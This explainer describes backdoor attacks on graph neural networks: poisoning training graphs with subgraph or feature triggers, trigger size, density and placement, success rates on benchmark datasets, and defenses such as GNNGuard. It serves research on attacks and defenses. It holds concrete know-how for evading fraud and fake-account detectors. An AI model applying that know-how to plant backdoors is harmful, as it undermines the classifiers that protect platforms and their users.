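# Backdoor attacks on graph neural networks

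## What is a backdoor in a graph neural network?

A graph is a set of nodes and the links between pairs of them. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and a link means that one paper cites another. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the links are bonds. Most graphs in machine learning also have node features, which are numbers that describe each node, for example by indicating which words occur in a paper. A graph neural network (GNN) learns from such graphs. It computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each node by repeatedly combining the node's vector with its neighbors' vectors, then makes predictions from the resulting vectors.

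A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a graph neural network (GNN). The model handles ordinary inputs normally, but gives an answer the attacker chose in advance whenever a particular pattern appears in the data. Researchers had already studied these attacks on image classifiers when two groups extended them to graphs in June 2020: Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, and Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*. Each group presented its attack as the first backdoor attack on GNNs. GNNs are used in fraud detection and malware analysis, so anyone these classifiers would catch has a reason to want a reliable way past them.

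### From a graph to a prediction

The step in which each node collects and combines its neighbors' vectors is message passing. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write one round of it as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ rounds, which starts as the node's features, and $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbors. The function $\phi$ combines the vectors, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the most common design, uses an average for $\phi$. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight each neighbor should get. Each round is one layer of the network, so in a two-layer GNN a node's final vector depends on its neighbors and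 their neighbors, but not on any pattern further away.

GNNs use these vectors for three tasks:

- Graph classification gives one label to a whole graph. A readout step pools all the node vectors into a single vector, and a classifier labels that. Zhang and colleagues, for example, took the network of accounts around a Twitter user as one graph and predicted whether the user was fake.
- Node classification labels a single node from its own final vector, for instance the topic of one paper in a citation network.
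- Link prediction takes the vectors of two nodes and estimates whether a link joins them.

### How the rule gets in

The trigger is the pattern that activates a backdoor. On graphs, it is usually a small subgraph, but it can also be a single node or a change to features. The target class is the label the attacker wants the model to give every input with the trigger. To plant the backdoor, the attacker attaches triggers to some training examples, called poisoned nodes or poisoned graphs, and changes their labels to the target class. Some attackers attach triggers only to examples that already belong to the target class, so they don't need to change any labels.

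The victim then does the rest by training as usual. For node classification, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, write the victim's training problem as

$$\min_\theta \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell(f_\theta(v), y_v) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell(f_\theta(a(v, g_v)), y_t)$$

The first sum runs over the ordinary labeled nodes $V_L$ with their labels $y_v$. The second runs over the poisoned nodes $V_P$, where $a(v, g_v)$ is node $v$ with its trigger $g_v$ attached and $y_t$ is the target class. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The victim cannot distinguish the poisoned nodes from the ordinary ones, since both have labels. The poisoned nodes may have little in common except the trigger and the label, so the simplest way for the model to fit them is to associate the trigger with the label. After deployment, the attacker attaches a trigger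 to any node whose predicted label they want to change.

### Measuring success

A backdoor attack needs a high attack success rate (ASR) without a sharp drop in clean accuracy. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. If clean accuracy fell sharply, the victim would notice on a validation set and might never deploy the model.

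Suppose a test set holds 200 nodes. The tester leaves 100 unchanged, and the model labels 83 of them correctly, so clean accuracy is 83%. The tester attaches a trigger to the other 100. Ten of these already belong to the target class, so predicting that class for them doesn't show that the trigger worked, and the formula in Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, excludes them. If the model assigns 81 of the remaining 90 to the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) is 81/90, or 90%. If the tester included the ten and the model also assigned them all to the target class, the ASR would be 91%.

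Even a correctly computed ASR is above zero for a classifier that nobody has attacked, because some of the classifier's mistakes assign inputs to the target class. Zhang and colleagues measured this baseline on three graph classification datasets and found that it was high.

| Share of non-target graphs assigned to the target class | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
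| Clean model, trigger in test graphs | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Backdoored model, trigger in test graphs | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

On COLLAB, a set of scientific collaboration networks, a model with no backdoor put a quarter of the test graphs into the target class, and adding the trigger to those graphs raised the share to 0.52. Zhang and colleagues attribute this rise to lost accuracy, because the trigger makes the classifier err more often and its errors lean toward the target class, which has the most training graphs. The backdoor raised the share further, to 0.75. On Twitter, the trigger alone added 0.05 and the backdoor added another 0.58. Few later papers report these baselines, which matter most when there are only two or three classes.

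### Other attacks that resemble a backdoor

In a test-time adversarial attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and searches for a small change to one input that flips the model's prediction, repeating the search for each new input. On a large graph this search takes a lot of computation because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes. With a backdoor, the attacker does most of the work before training, and attacking each new target then takes very little computation.

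Poisoning without a trigger corrupts the training data so that the trained model performs badly, either in general or on chosen nodes. These errors occur on unmodified inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything at test time. A backdoor attacker must act during training and again at test time, and the model appears to work normally in between.

Poisoning the training data can make an attack succeed more often than attacking only at test time. Dai and colleagues (2023) compared their backdoor on a large citation graph with two test-time attacks that attach new nodes to the target. Against three GNNs with some built-in protection, the test-time attacks succeeded on 42 to 74% of targets and the backdoor on 94 to 97%. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, tested the same backdoor against the same kinds of protection, with more poisoned nodes, and it succeeded on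 79 to 95% of targets. Their own defense, designed against backdoors, reduced that to about 3%.

### Who the attacker is, and what they know

Most papers on node classification assume that the attacker contributes training data. On a social network, an attacker could register fake accounts, link them to chosen users and file false reports about those users, since platforms take many labels from user reports. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar scenario for graph classification, where a company crowdsources its training graphs and some contributors are malicious.

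This attacker can see the training graph but does not know which GNN the victim will train. The attacker therefore usually trains a surrogate model, a GNN that stands in for the unknown one, and uses it to design triggers. Dai and colleagues used a two-layer GCN as the surrogate and then attacked a GCN, a GAT and a GraphSAGE model. Without a defense, the ASR averaged over the three was between 92 and 97% on four datasets. The three victims are close relatives, so these results are weaker evidence about victims with very different designs. In 2026, Yang, Tang and colleagues measured an ASR of 92 to 100% for the same attack without a defense, and under 4% with their own defense.

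It is generous to assume that an attacker can see the whole training graph, since someone who runs a few hundred fake accounts on a social network sees only a small part of it. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) describes the need for training data and labels as a common limitation of current attacks, and leaves attacks that need little or no data to future work.

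Another kind of attacker supplies the model. Developers often download a pretrained GNN, add a small classifier and adjust the result on their own data, a step known as fine-tuning. In the version that Xi and colleagues studied, the attacker alters the parameters of a pretrained GNN but keeps its architecture, because a user could spot a change there by checking the specification. The attacker doesn't know which classifier the user will add or how the fine-tuning will go, but has a small sample of data from the user's task. About 1% of the task's training data was often enough for the attack to work. A contractor who trains a model for its owner has even more control, because they can change the data, architecture and training as they like.

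The attacker may also be a participant in federated learning, in which several parties, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own graphs and sends back only the changes to the parameters. A malicious client can submit changes that carry a backdoor. It knows the shared model and its own data but cannot see the other clients' graphs.

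Papers classify attacks from these positions as white-box, gray-box or black-box, but they draw the boundaries differently, so a reader can learn little from the label alone about what an attack requires. Pan and Chen call an attacker gray-box if they see the training graph but not the victim's architecture. The 2024 survey by Yang and colleagues classifies the federated client as gray-box and attackers who only tamper with part of the collected training data as black-box.

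### The usual test, and its four datasets

Studies of node classification have settled on one protocol, which Dai and colleagues describe in detail. The tester removes a random 20% of the nodes, and the attacker poisons the training graph formed by the other 80%. The tester later adds triggers to half of the removed nodes to measure the attack success rate (ASR), and leaves the other half clean to measure clean accuracy. The attacker never sees the removed nodes during training. This inductive setting matches a platform that keeps gaining users after it has trained its model. A trigger usually has three nodes.

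The four recurring public datasets are Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv, which are citation networks, and Flickr, which links images whose captions share properties. The accuracy figures in the table below are from Dai and colleagues, for models trained on unpoisoned graphs. The last column, from Pan and Chen, gives the average similarity between a clean node's features and those of its neighbors, on a scale from −1 to 1.

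| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Classes | Accuracy without attack | Similarity to neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 83.1% | 0.18 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 84.9% | 0.26 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 7 | 46.4% | 0.32 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 65.5% | 0.83 |

Some papers print about twice as many links for the citation networks, apparently because they count each link in both directions.

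On Cora, the protocol leaves about 271 nodes for measuring the attack success rate, so one percentage point is fewer than three nodes, and small gaps between methods are mostly noise even when researchers average five runs. On Flickr, the unattacked model is wrong more than half the time. The number of poisoned nodes also varies between papers. Dai and colleagues poisoned 10 nodes on Cora and 160 on OGB-arxiv, while Pan and Chen poisoned 40 and 565, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

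### Homophily

The last column of the table gives a measure of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share labels or have similar features. For example, papers mostly cite papers on related topics, and people mostly befriend people like themselves. Homophily matters to attackers and defenders because a trigger designed without regard to similarity breaks this pattern, and a defender can look for links between unlike nodes. Pan and Chen found that on OGB-arxiv the trigger nodes of Xi and colleagues' attack, which does not take similarity into account, scored −0.10, compared with 0.83 for clean nodes.

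The attacker can respond by making trigger nodes resemble the nodes they attach to. Dai and colleagues required this in their attack, and its trigger nodes scored 0.80 on the same graph. Similarity is a weaker signal on Cora, where even clean nodes average only 0.18 and those trigger nodes average 0.16.

### Why images are a poor guide

Many ideas about backdoors come from image classifiers, where a typical trigger is a small patch of pixels in a fixed place. A graph has no fixed places because its nodes have no coordinates or natural order, and the number of nodes varies between graphs. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to define what inserting a trigger means. They chose nodes at random in each graph and replaced the links among them with the trigger's links. Links are also either present or absent, whereas an attacker can change a pixel's brightness by an amount too small to see.

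Inspecting the training data by eye is also of little use. Hardly anyone can tell from a row of word counts and a handful of links that a label is false, whereas a person looking through training images can notice a mislabeled stop sign. Yang, Tang and colleagues list this difficulty first among their reasons why graph backdoors are hard to defend against.

The main difference from images is that nodes are not separate examples. Altering one training image leaves the others unchanged, but in a graph, message passing feeds each node's data into its neighbors' predictions. An attacker can therefore change how the model classifies a user by linking new accounts to theirs, without touching that user's own data. Dai and colleagues avoided poisoning nodes with many links, because a false label there could also spoil predictions for the surrounding nodes and lower clean accuracy enough to reveal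 the attack.

Defenses developed for image models work inconsistently on graph neural networks. Pan and Chen tested a popular one, anti-backdoor learning, against an attack with in-distribution triggers, whose features resemble those of ordinary nodes. The attack success rate stayed at 95% or higher on Cora, PubMed and Flickr, and fell to 51% on OGB-arxiv. On Flickr, the same defense reduced the success rate of two other attacks to zero.

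## How does a trigger's signal reach the prediction?

A trigger attached to a node changes the node's predicted label only if it changes the node's final vector enough, and a neighbor's features enter that vector only through message passing. The links around the node affect how much of the trigger's signal reaches it, and the classifier's weights affect whether that signal helps the attacker.

Pan, Chen and colleagues work this out for a simplified GNN without the nonlinear function $\sigma$ and without weight matrices between the rounds. What remains after $l$ rounds is a weighted sum of the nodes' features:

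$$h_v^{(l)} = \sum_u \pi_{vu}^{(l)} x_u$$

Here $x_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$, and $\pi_{vu}^{(l)}$ is the weight with which those features reach node $v$. The weights depend only on the links.

### New links and changed features

An attacker can add links, which turns each weight $\pi$ into a new weight $\pi'$, or change the features of node $u$ by some amount $\Delta x_u$. Subtracting the old vector from the new one gives the shift:

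$$\Delta h_v^{(l)} = \sum_u \left(\pi_{vu}^{\prime(l)} - \pi_{vu}^{(l)}\right) x_u + \sum_u \pi_{vu}^{\prime(l)} \Delta x_u$$

The left sum is the effect of new links. It includes the trigger node's features, because that node had a weight of zero before the attack, and the weight that shifts from ordinary neighbors to the trigger node. This sum is zero if the attacker only edits features. The right sum is the effect of changed features, and it is zero if the attacker only adds nodes.

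The shift also has to point the right way. The classifier has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$, and the class's score is the product of $w_c$ and $h_v$. Pan and colleagues take the loss for the target class $y_t$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that class, and calculate how it changes with $h_v$. The loss can fall only if

$$\left\langle w_{y_t} - \bar{w}_v,\ \Delta h_v^{(l)} \right\rangle > 0$$

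where $\bar{w}_v$ is the average of all the class weight vectors, each weighted by the probability that the model currently gives its class. With two classes, this simply means that the shift must raise the target class's score by more than it raises the other's.

The paper states the condition for small shifts because its proof drops the higher-order terms. But the condition holds for shifts of any size, since this loss is a convex function of $h_v$, and a convex function can fall in a given direction only if its initial slope there is negative. A lower loss does not guarantee a new label, however, as a small example shows.

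### One strong trigger node or many weak ones

Take a GNN with a single round that averages a node's features with those of its $d$ neighbors. The features are single numbers, and a positive average means the target class. The node and its neighbors each contribute −1. The attacker links one trigger node that contributes $+t$, so the average now covers $d+2$ nodes:

$$\frac{t - (d+1)}{d+2}$$

This is positive only when $t$ exceeds $d+1$, so a node with 3 neighbors flips when $t$ is above 4, and a node with 20 neighbors flips when $t$ is above 21.

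The shift is $(t+1)/(d+2)$, which is positive whenever $t$ is above −1. A trigger node with $t = 1$ therefore meets the condition on every target but flips none of them. Part of the shift comes from the ordinary nodes losing weight. With $d = 3$ and $t = 5$, the trigger node adds 1.0, and the four ordinary nodes add another 0.2 because their weights drop from 1/4 to 1/5.

If the attacker links $m$ trigger nodes to the target, the requirement becomes $mt > d+1$. For a target with 3 neighbors, the attacker can use one trigger node with $t$ just above 4 or five trigger nodes with $t = 1$. Yang and colleagues based their 2026 defense on this choice between one strong node and several weaker ones, using one score for how much a single node influences its neighbors and another for how closely a group of trigger nodes fits together.

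The strength $t$ depends on both the trigger and the weights the model has learned. Poisoned training helps the attacker because, when the ordinary evidence around a poisoned node points to another class, the model can fit the false label by putting more weight on whatever the triggers have in common.

Some strength is available without any poisoning. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, left a trained two-layer GCN unchanged and read its weights to design a single trigger node. They call this a backdoor, though it plants no rule and exploits preferences the model already has. They dropped the nonlinear function and multiplied the weight matrices together. The trigger node $u$ then adds to the margin between the other classes and the target class an amount

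$$\tilde{s}_u^v \, x^u \delta_t$$

where $\tilde{s}_u^v$ is the weight of the paths from $u$ to the target $v$, $x^u$ holds the trigger's features (each 0 or 1), and $\delta_t$ records how strongly each feature favors the other classes over the target class. The attacker wants this amount as low as possible. The path weight is always positive, so it scales the result without changing which features are best. The attacker switches on the $q$ features with the lowest values in $\delta_t$ and can use the same trigger node against every target.

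On a 2,485-node version of Cora, a trigger that switched on 100 of the 1,433 features succeeded on 87 to 99% of nodes, depending on the target class. On PubMed, a trigger using 10 of the 500 features succeeded on 98 to 100%. These rates were within three percentage points of those from the best method Chen and colleagues tried, which used gradients from the full nonlinear network. This is decent evidence that the linear simplification loses little, at least for a two-layer GCN. When Chen and colleagues had to design triggers on a surrogate model, success rates on Cora ranged from 44 to 99%.

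### Degree weights in a GCN

A GCN does not use a plain average. The weight between two linked nodes depends on how many links each has, which is its degree:

$$\pi_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v + 1)(d_u + 1)}}$$

A target with 3 neighbors plus a trigger node has $d_v = 4$. If the trigger node has no other link, its weight is $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 2} = 0.316$. A neighbor with 10 links gets $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 11} = 0.135$, and the target's own features get 0.2. A new account with a single link thus counts more than twice as much as an established neighbor with 10.

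With these weights, and with every ordinary node still sending −1, the trigger node needs a strength of only 1.9 to flip the target's prediction. The table compares the two rules when every ordinary neighbor has 10 links.

| Neighbors of the target | Strength needed, plain average | Strength needed, GCN |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 21 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 51 | 21.5 |

High-degree targets are harder to attack under both rules because more ordinary neighbors also influence the prediction. In experiments, Chen and colleagues sorted nodes by degree into four equal groups and found that the trigger needed more features to flip the predictions of higher-degree nodes. They suggest that giving vulnerable nodes more links might protect them.

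An attacker can also link the trigger node to the target's neighbors. In a test by Chen and colleagues, this raised the attack's success rate on Cora from 46–60% to 66–87% across six target classes, but it created more suspicious links per target. They add that a trigger can work without being directly linked to the target, but give no figures for this.

In two tests, adding a second node to the trigger raised the attack's success rate, but going from two nodes to five changed it little. In the attack by Dai and colleagues, one trigger node links to the target and any others connect to the target only through that node. Their success rate on OGB-arxiv without a defense was 83.0% with one trigger node, 98.9% with two and 97.8% with five. Pan and colleagues repeated the measurement and got 83.5%, 97.1% and 97.7%.

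### Distance and depth

A GNN with $K$ layers carries features at most $K$ links, so even a strong trigger three links from the target has no effect on a two-layer GNN's prediction.

Within that range, a trigger's influence still weakens with distance. In a two-layer GCN, the weight between two nodes is the sum over all two-step paths, where a step can also stay in place. The trigger node from the example, linked directly to the target, has a weight of $0.316 \times (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.221$. If the attacker links it instead to a neighbor that already had 10 links, only one path remains and the weight falls to 0.029, so the trigger would have to be more than seven times as strong to contribute the same amount.

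More layers let a trigger act from further away, but they also bring in more ordinary nodes and eventually reverse the advantage of having few links. As rounds accumulate in a connected graph, the GCN weight of node $u$ becomes proportional to $\sqrt{d_u + 1}$. The neighbor with 10 links then outweighs the one-link trigger node by a factor of 2.3, the same factor by which the trigger node outweighed it after one round. Practical GNNs seldom have enough layers to approach this limit, and the experiments described here mostly use two. Chen and colleagues varied the number of layers in their surrogate tests, but they also changed the data split and initialization, so those results do not isolate the effect of depth.

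### What happens to the neighbors

In a two-layer GCN, the trigger's features also reach the target's neighbors, with a weight of $0.316 \times 0.135 = 0.043$ for a neighbor with 10 links. That is about a fifth of what the target receives, and the neighbor has more evidence from ordinary nodes to offset it. A trigger just strong enough to flip the target's prediction will rarely flip such a neighbor's, but a much stronger one could. The attacker therefore has a reason to make the trigger no stronger than needed.

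The false label on a poisoned node can also cause wrong predictions on nearby nodes. The usual measure, clean accuracy, shows little overall damage. On Cora, Pan and colleagues recorded clean accuracy between 82.2 and 84.1% under four attacks, against 83.9% for a GCN trained on a clean graph. But clean accuracy is averaged over many nodes, so harm confined to the neighbors of a few targets would barely change it.

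The target's own surroundings change more visibly. On OGB-arxiv, the average similarity of clean nodes to their neighbors was more than 0.8. For poisoned nodes, it was between 0.53 and 0.71 under three attacks that add trigger nodes, and 0.09 under one that edits features. On Flickr, the feature attack had almost no effect, with an average of 0.31 for poisoned nodes and 0.32 for clean ones. Pan and colleagues also offer a proof that any effective attack lowers this similarity on average. For attacks that add links, though, the proof assumes that the new neighborhood is less similar to the target by some positive margin, which is most of the conclusion, so the measurements are better evidence.

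### Attention and other architectures

In a GAT, the weight of each neighbor depends on its features as well as its links. The network computes an attention score for each neighbor and for the node itself, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, in proportion to $e^{\text{score}}$. If the ordinary nodes in the averaging example all have a score of 0 and the trigger node has a score of $s$, the target flips when

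$$t > \frac{d+1}{e^s}$$

At $s = 3$, a trigger needs a strength of only 2.5 instead of 51 against a target with 50 neighbors, so attention can cancel the protection of a high degree. At $s = -3$, it needs a strength of 80 even against a target with 3 neighbors. The features that make the trigger look like the target class may also raise or lower its attention score, and the attacker cannot check this on the victim's model.

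The evidence is mixed in this way. The table gives Dai and colleagues' results for their own attack and that of Xi and colleagues, by victim architecture. The figures are success rates without a defense, in percent, with the spread over five runs. GraphSAGE, the middle column, handles a node's own vector separately from the average of its neighbors' vectors.

| Attack and dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
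|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, Cora | 98.9 ± 0.8 | 99.5 ± 0.4 | 72.3 ± 27.7 |
| Xi and colleagues, Flickr | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 66.2 ± 34.9 |
| Xi and colleagues, OGB-arxiv | 75.2 ± 1.4 | 55.5 ± 2.3 | 94.3 ± 2.5 |
| Dai and colleagues, Cora | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 92.7 ± 2.1 | 99.3 ± 0.7 |
| Dai and colleagues, Flickr | 96.9 ± 2.3 | 98.9 ± 0.3 | 96.5 ± 4.4 |
| Dai and colleagues, OGB-arxiv | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 91.0 ± 0.8 | 100 ± 0.0 |

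On PubMed every combination was above 91%. For Xi and colleagues' attack, the GAT was the hardest model to backdoor on Cora and Flickr and the easiest on OGB-arxiv. The same attack did far better in some runs than in others, with spreads of 28 and 35 points. The surrogate was always a GCN, so a lower figure for another architecture may also reflect poor transfer rather than resistance.

Some GNNs weight links in ways meant to resist attacks. GNNGuard, for example, gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes. On OGB-arxiv, Pan and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of Xi and colleagues' attack from 93% to 1%, but an attack with in-distribution triggers still succeeded 97% of the time. Results conflict for Dai and colleagues' attack, which uses trigger nodes that resemble their targets. On Flickr, Dai and colleagues measured a 99.9% success rate against GNNGuard, while Pan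 and colleagues measured zero with twice as many poisoned nodes. This gap suggests that the tuning of the attack or of GNNGuard matters at least as much as the architecture.

### Whole-graph labels

When the GNN labels an entire graph, the trigger's signal must also pass through the readout, which pools all node vectors into one. Mean pooling averages the vectors. If an attacker adds 3 trigger nodes to a graph of 60, they make up 3 of the 63 vectors and carry 4.8% of the weight in the average. Added to a graph of 600, they carry 0.5%. Sum pooling adds the vectors without dividing, so the trigger nodes contribute the same amount in both graphs.

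Sum pooling helps the attacker when the trigger uses a direction that ordinary nodes leave empty. If one entry of the vector is 1 for trigger nodes and 0 for all others, the sum is 3 in any graph with the trigger and 0 in any graph without it, so the model can learn one cutoff that works at every size. The mean is 0.048 in the 63-node graph and 0.005 in the larger one, so a cutoff learned on small graphs can miss the trigger in large ones. Sum pooling gives no such advantage when every ordinary node contributes −1 and the classifier checks only the sign of the result. The sum and the mean then always have the same sign, and each of the 3 trigger nodes needs a strength above 20 in the 63-node graph with either method.

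Message passing reduces this dilution because it spreads part of the trigger's signal to every node within $K$ links before the readout. If the 3 trigger nodes have 12 ordinary neighbors between them, then after just one layer the signal is present in 15 of the 63 node vectors, nearly a quarter.

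## How does a fixed subgraph change the label of a whole graph?

A trigger of a few nodes can have little effect on the readout of a large graph. In their 2020 attack on graph classification, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a larger trigger for datasets with larger graphs and gave it a shape that is rare in those graphs.

The attacker draws a random subgraph with $t$ nodes to serve as the trigger. In each training graph they want to poison, they pick $t$ nodes at random, match them at random to the trigger's nodes, and replace all links among the chosen nodes with the trigger's links. The links from these nodes to the rest of the graph stay unchanged. The attacker then relabels the graph. Once the victim has trained the model, the attacker makes the same replacement in any graph they want misclassified.

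The attack adds no nodes and doesn't edit features directly, but the new links still change the features because Zhang and colleagues used each node's degree as its feature.

### Four parameters and three datasets

The attacker chooses four parameters:

- Trigger size is the number of nodes $t$. Zhang and colleagues set it as a share of the average graph in the dataset, rounded up.
- Trigger density is the share of node pairs in the trigger that have a link.
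- The synthesis method is the random model that draws the subgraph.
- Poisoning intensity is the share of training graphs that the attacker poisons.

With $e$ links in the trigger, its density is

$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

Zhang and colleagues avoided triggers with every possible link (a density of 1) because a defender could search for complete subgraphs. By default, they used a trigger size of 20% of the average graph's nodes, a density of 0.8 and a poisoning intensity of 5%. On Twitter, where the average graph has 63 nodes, the trigger has 13 nodes and about 62 of the 78 possible links.

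Each Bitcoin graph shows one transaction and the transactions that exchanged currency with it, and the model labels that transaction licit or illicit. In COLLAB, the model predicts which of three physics fields a researcher works in. On Bitcoin and Twitter, the target class is the harmless one, so a successful attack evades fraud detection. The attacked model is a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums neighbors' vectors instead of averaging them.

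| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 658 | 1,481 | 5,000 |
| Average nodes | 11.5 | 63.1 | 73.5 |
| Average density | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Trigger nodes | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Poisoned training graphs | 22 | 49 | 166 |
| Attack success rate | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, clean model | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy, backdoored model | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The attack succeeded more often as trigger size, trigger density or poisoning intensity increased. On Twitter, a trigger of 19 nodes, or 30% of the average graph, reached a 90% success rate. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 0.03 for this trigger, but elsewhere they report the same loss for the 20% trigger, for which their tables show 0.02. The difference in accuracy loss between the two triggers is therefore unclear, though probably small.

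Overall accuracy understates some of the damage. A clean model classified 19% of Twitter's fake accounts as genuine, and the backdoored model misclassified 28% of them without any trigger. About half the test accounts are fake, so this increase alone would lower accuracy by about 4.5 points. Accuracy fell by only 2 points, which implies that the model got better at recognizing genuine accounts. A platform that mainly wants to catch fakes would therefore lose more than the accuracy figure suggests. On COLLAB, the share of untriggered graphs from other classes that the model assigned to the target class rose from 25% to 37%.

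### Why random triggers beat realistic ones

The default synthesis method is the Erdős–Rényi model, which links each pair of nodes independently with probability $\rho$. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two models that imitate natural networks. The small-world model places the nodes in a ring, links each to its nearest neighbors and then moves some links at random. The preferential attachment model adds nodes one at a time, and each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links.

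Preferential attachment cannot produce a dense trigger. If it starts with $k$ unlinked nodes and gives each later node $k$ links, a trigger with $t$ nodes has $k(t-k)$ links, which is at most $t^2/4$. For 13 nodes, the density is at most about 0.54. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared all three models at a density of 0.4, and Erdős–Rényi triggers had the highest success rates.

They suspect that the other two kinds of trigger look too much like subgraphs in clean graphs, so the model is less likely to associate them with the target class. This explanation is less convincing for the small-world triggers, because each link was moved with a probability of 0.8. That leaves little of the ring's local structure, so those triggers were close to random.

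Another experiment supports the general idea better. Zhang and colleagues deleted links from the Twitter graphs to vary their average density from 0.1 to 0.5, and kept the trigger's density at 0.3. The success rate mostly fell as the graphs became denser, but it also dipped when their density matched the trigger's.

The trigger does not have to be the same subgraph every time. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger for each Twitter graph, the attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 82% for a fixed trigger. They suggest the random triggers are structurally similar and may be identical once their nodes are renamed. But exact matches must be very rare, since 13 nodes with 62 links can form more than two million different shapes. The model probably learns a more general feature, such as an unusually dense patch, so a defender who looks for one repeated subgraph would miss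 the random triggers.

Searching for dense subgraphs did not work either, even though Zhang and colleagues gave the search method the trigger's size. It found the trigger in 13% of the triggered graphs on Bitcoin, 5% on Twitter and 2% on COLLAB. Deleting the links in the subgraphs it found cut accuracy to between 0.53 and 0.59 but left the attack's success rates above 70%.

### Where to put the trigger

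Where the trigger was placed made little difference on Bitcoin and COLLAB, but a large one on Twitter. Random placement succeeded 82% of the time there, compared with 68% on the nodes with the most links, 55% on those with the fewest and 28% on the most densely linked group. The standard backdoored model also classified 28% of fake accounts as genuine without a trigger. A trigger with a density of 0.8 probably changes very little when the chosen nodes already have most of the possible links.

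In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) used GNNExplainer, which scores how much each part of a graph influenced a prediction, to choose where to place the trigger. They compared random placement with placement on the most and least important nodes. They tested on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, and a set of Facebook activity graphs, with a trigger size of 20% and a poisoning intensity of 5%.

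| Attack success rate (%) | Random nodes | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, Mutagenicity | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.7 |
| GIN, Facebook | 100 | 95.4 | 100 |
| GraphSAGE, Mutagenicity | 79.7 | 73.6 | 82.2 |
| GraphSAGE, Facebook | 64.2 | 67.2 | 69.6 |

Placing the trigger on the least important nodes worked about as well as placing it on random ones. Xu and colleagues recommend the least important nodes because a trigger there should be harder to detect, but they did not test this with a detector. They think the most important nodes did worse because the trigger overwrites the part of the graph that identifies its true class, so the GNN has to use more of its capacity to tell the classes apart and has less left for learning the trigger.

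### Triggers built from rare motifs

Motifs are small patterns of linked nodes that recur in a network. *Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) used the eight possible patterns of three or four linked nodes as triggers and counted how often each occurred in four datasets. Patterns that were rare or absent usually made better triggers. In NCI1, a set of molecules, the triangle and four of the six four-node patterns never occurred, and these worked better than the patterns that did. Common patterns worked better when they appeared more in the target class than in the others. The study also found that counting patterns in 5% of the data gave nearly the same result as counting them in all of it.

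They then looked for the best position for the trigger by removing each of the highest-degree nodes in turn and measuring how much a surrogate model's output changed. They placed the trigger on the nodes whose removal changed the output most.

The table shows their results for a GCN with 10% of the training graphs poisoned and triggers of at most four nodes.

| Attack success rate (%) | Random trigger, random position | Motif, random position | Motif, chosen position |
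|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS (proteins) | 51.5 | 71.9 | 88.6 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 49.4 | 92.7 | 96.9 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 76.2 | 96.1 | 98.3 |
| DBLP_v1 (publications) | 14.3 | 31.6 | 64.6 |

Across all four datasets and three GNN designs, the average success rate was 56% for random triggers, 77% for motifs in random positions and 85% for motifs in chosen positions. Most of the gain came from the trigger's shape. Zheng and colleagues gave no clean-model baseline for these two-class datasets, so the rates overstate how much the backdoor contributed.

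Their preference for important nodes conflicts with the findings of Xu and colleagues. Trigger size may explain the difference. A trigger covering a fifth of the graph can destroy the evidence for the true class. A four-node trigger leaves most of that evidence in place, so it may need an influential position to have any effect. The two groups also measured importance differently and used different datasets, so this explanation is only a guess.

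Position selection also makes the attack less practical. Zheng and colleagues trained the surrogate on confidence scores from the victim's model, so the attacker must query that model extensively before planting the backdoor. They acknowledge that these queries could expose the attack.

The backdoored models also responded to shapes that resembled the trigger. When the training trigger on the AIDS dataset was a triangle, the backdoor worked on 84.1% of graphs with a triangle and 84.6% of graphs with a four-node ring. Every node in either shape has two neighbors within the shape, so a GNN that averages over neighbors computes similar vectors for both. This fits Zhang and colleagues' result with random triggers.

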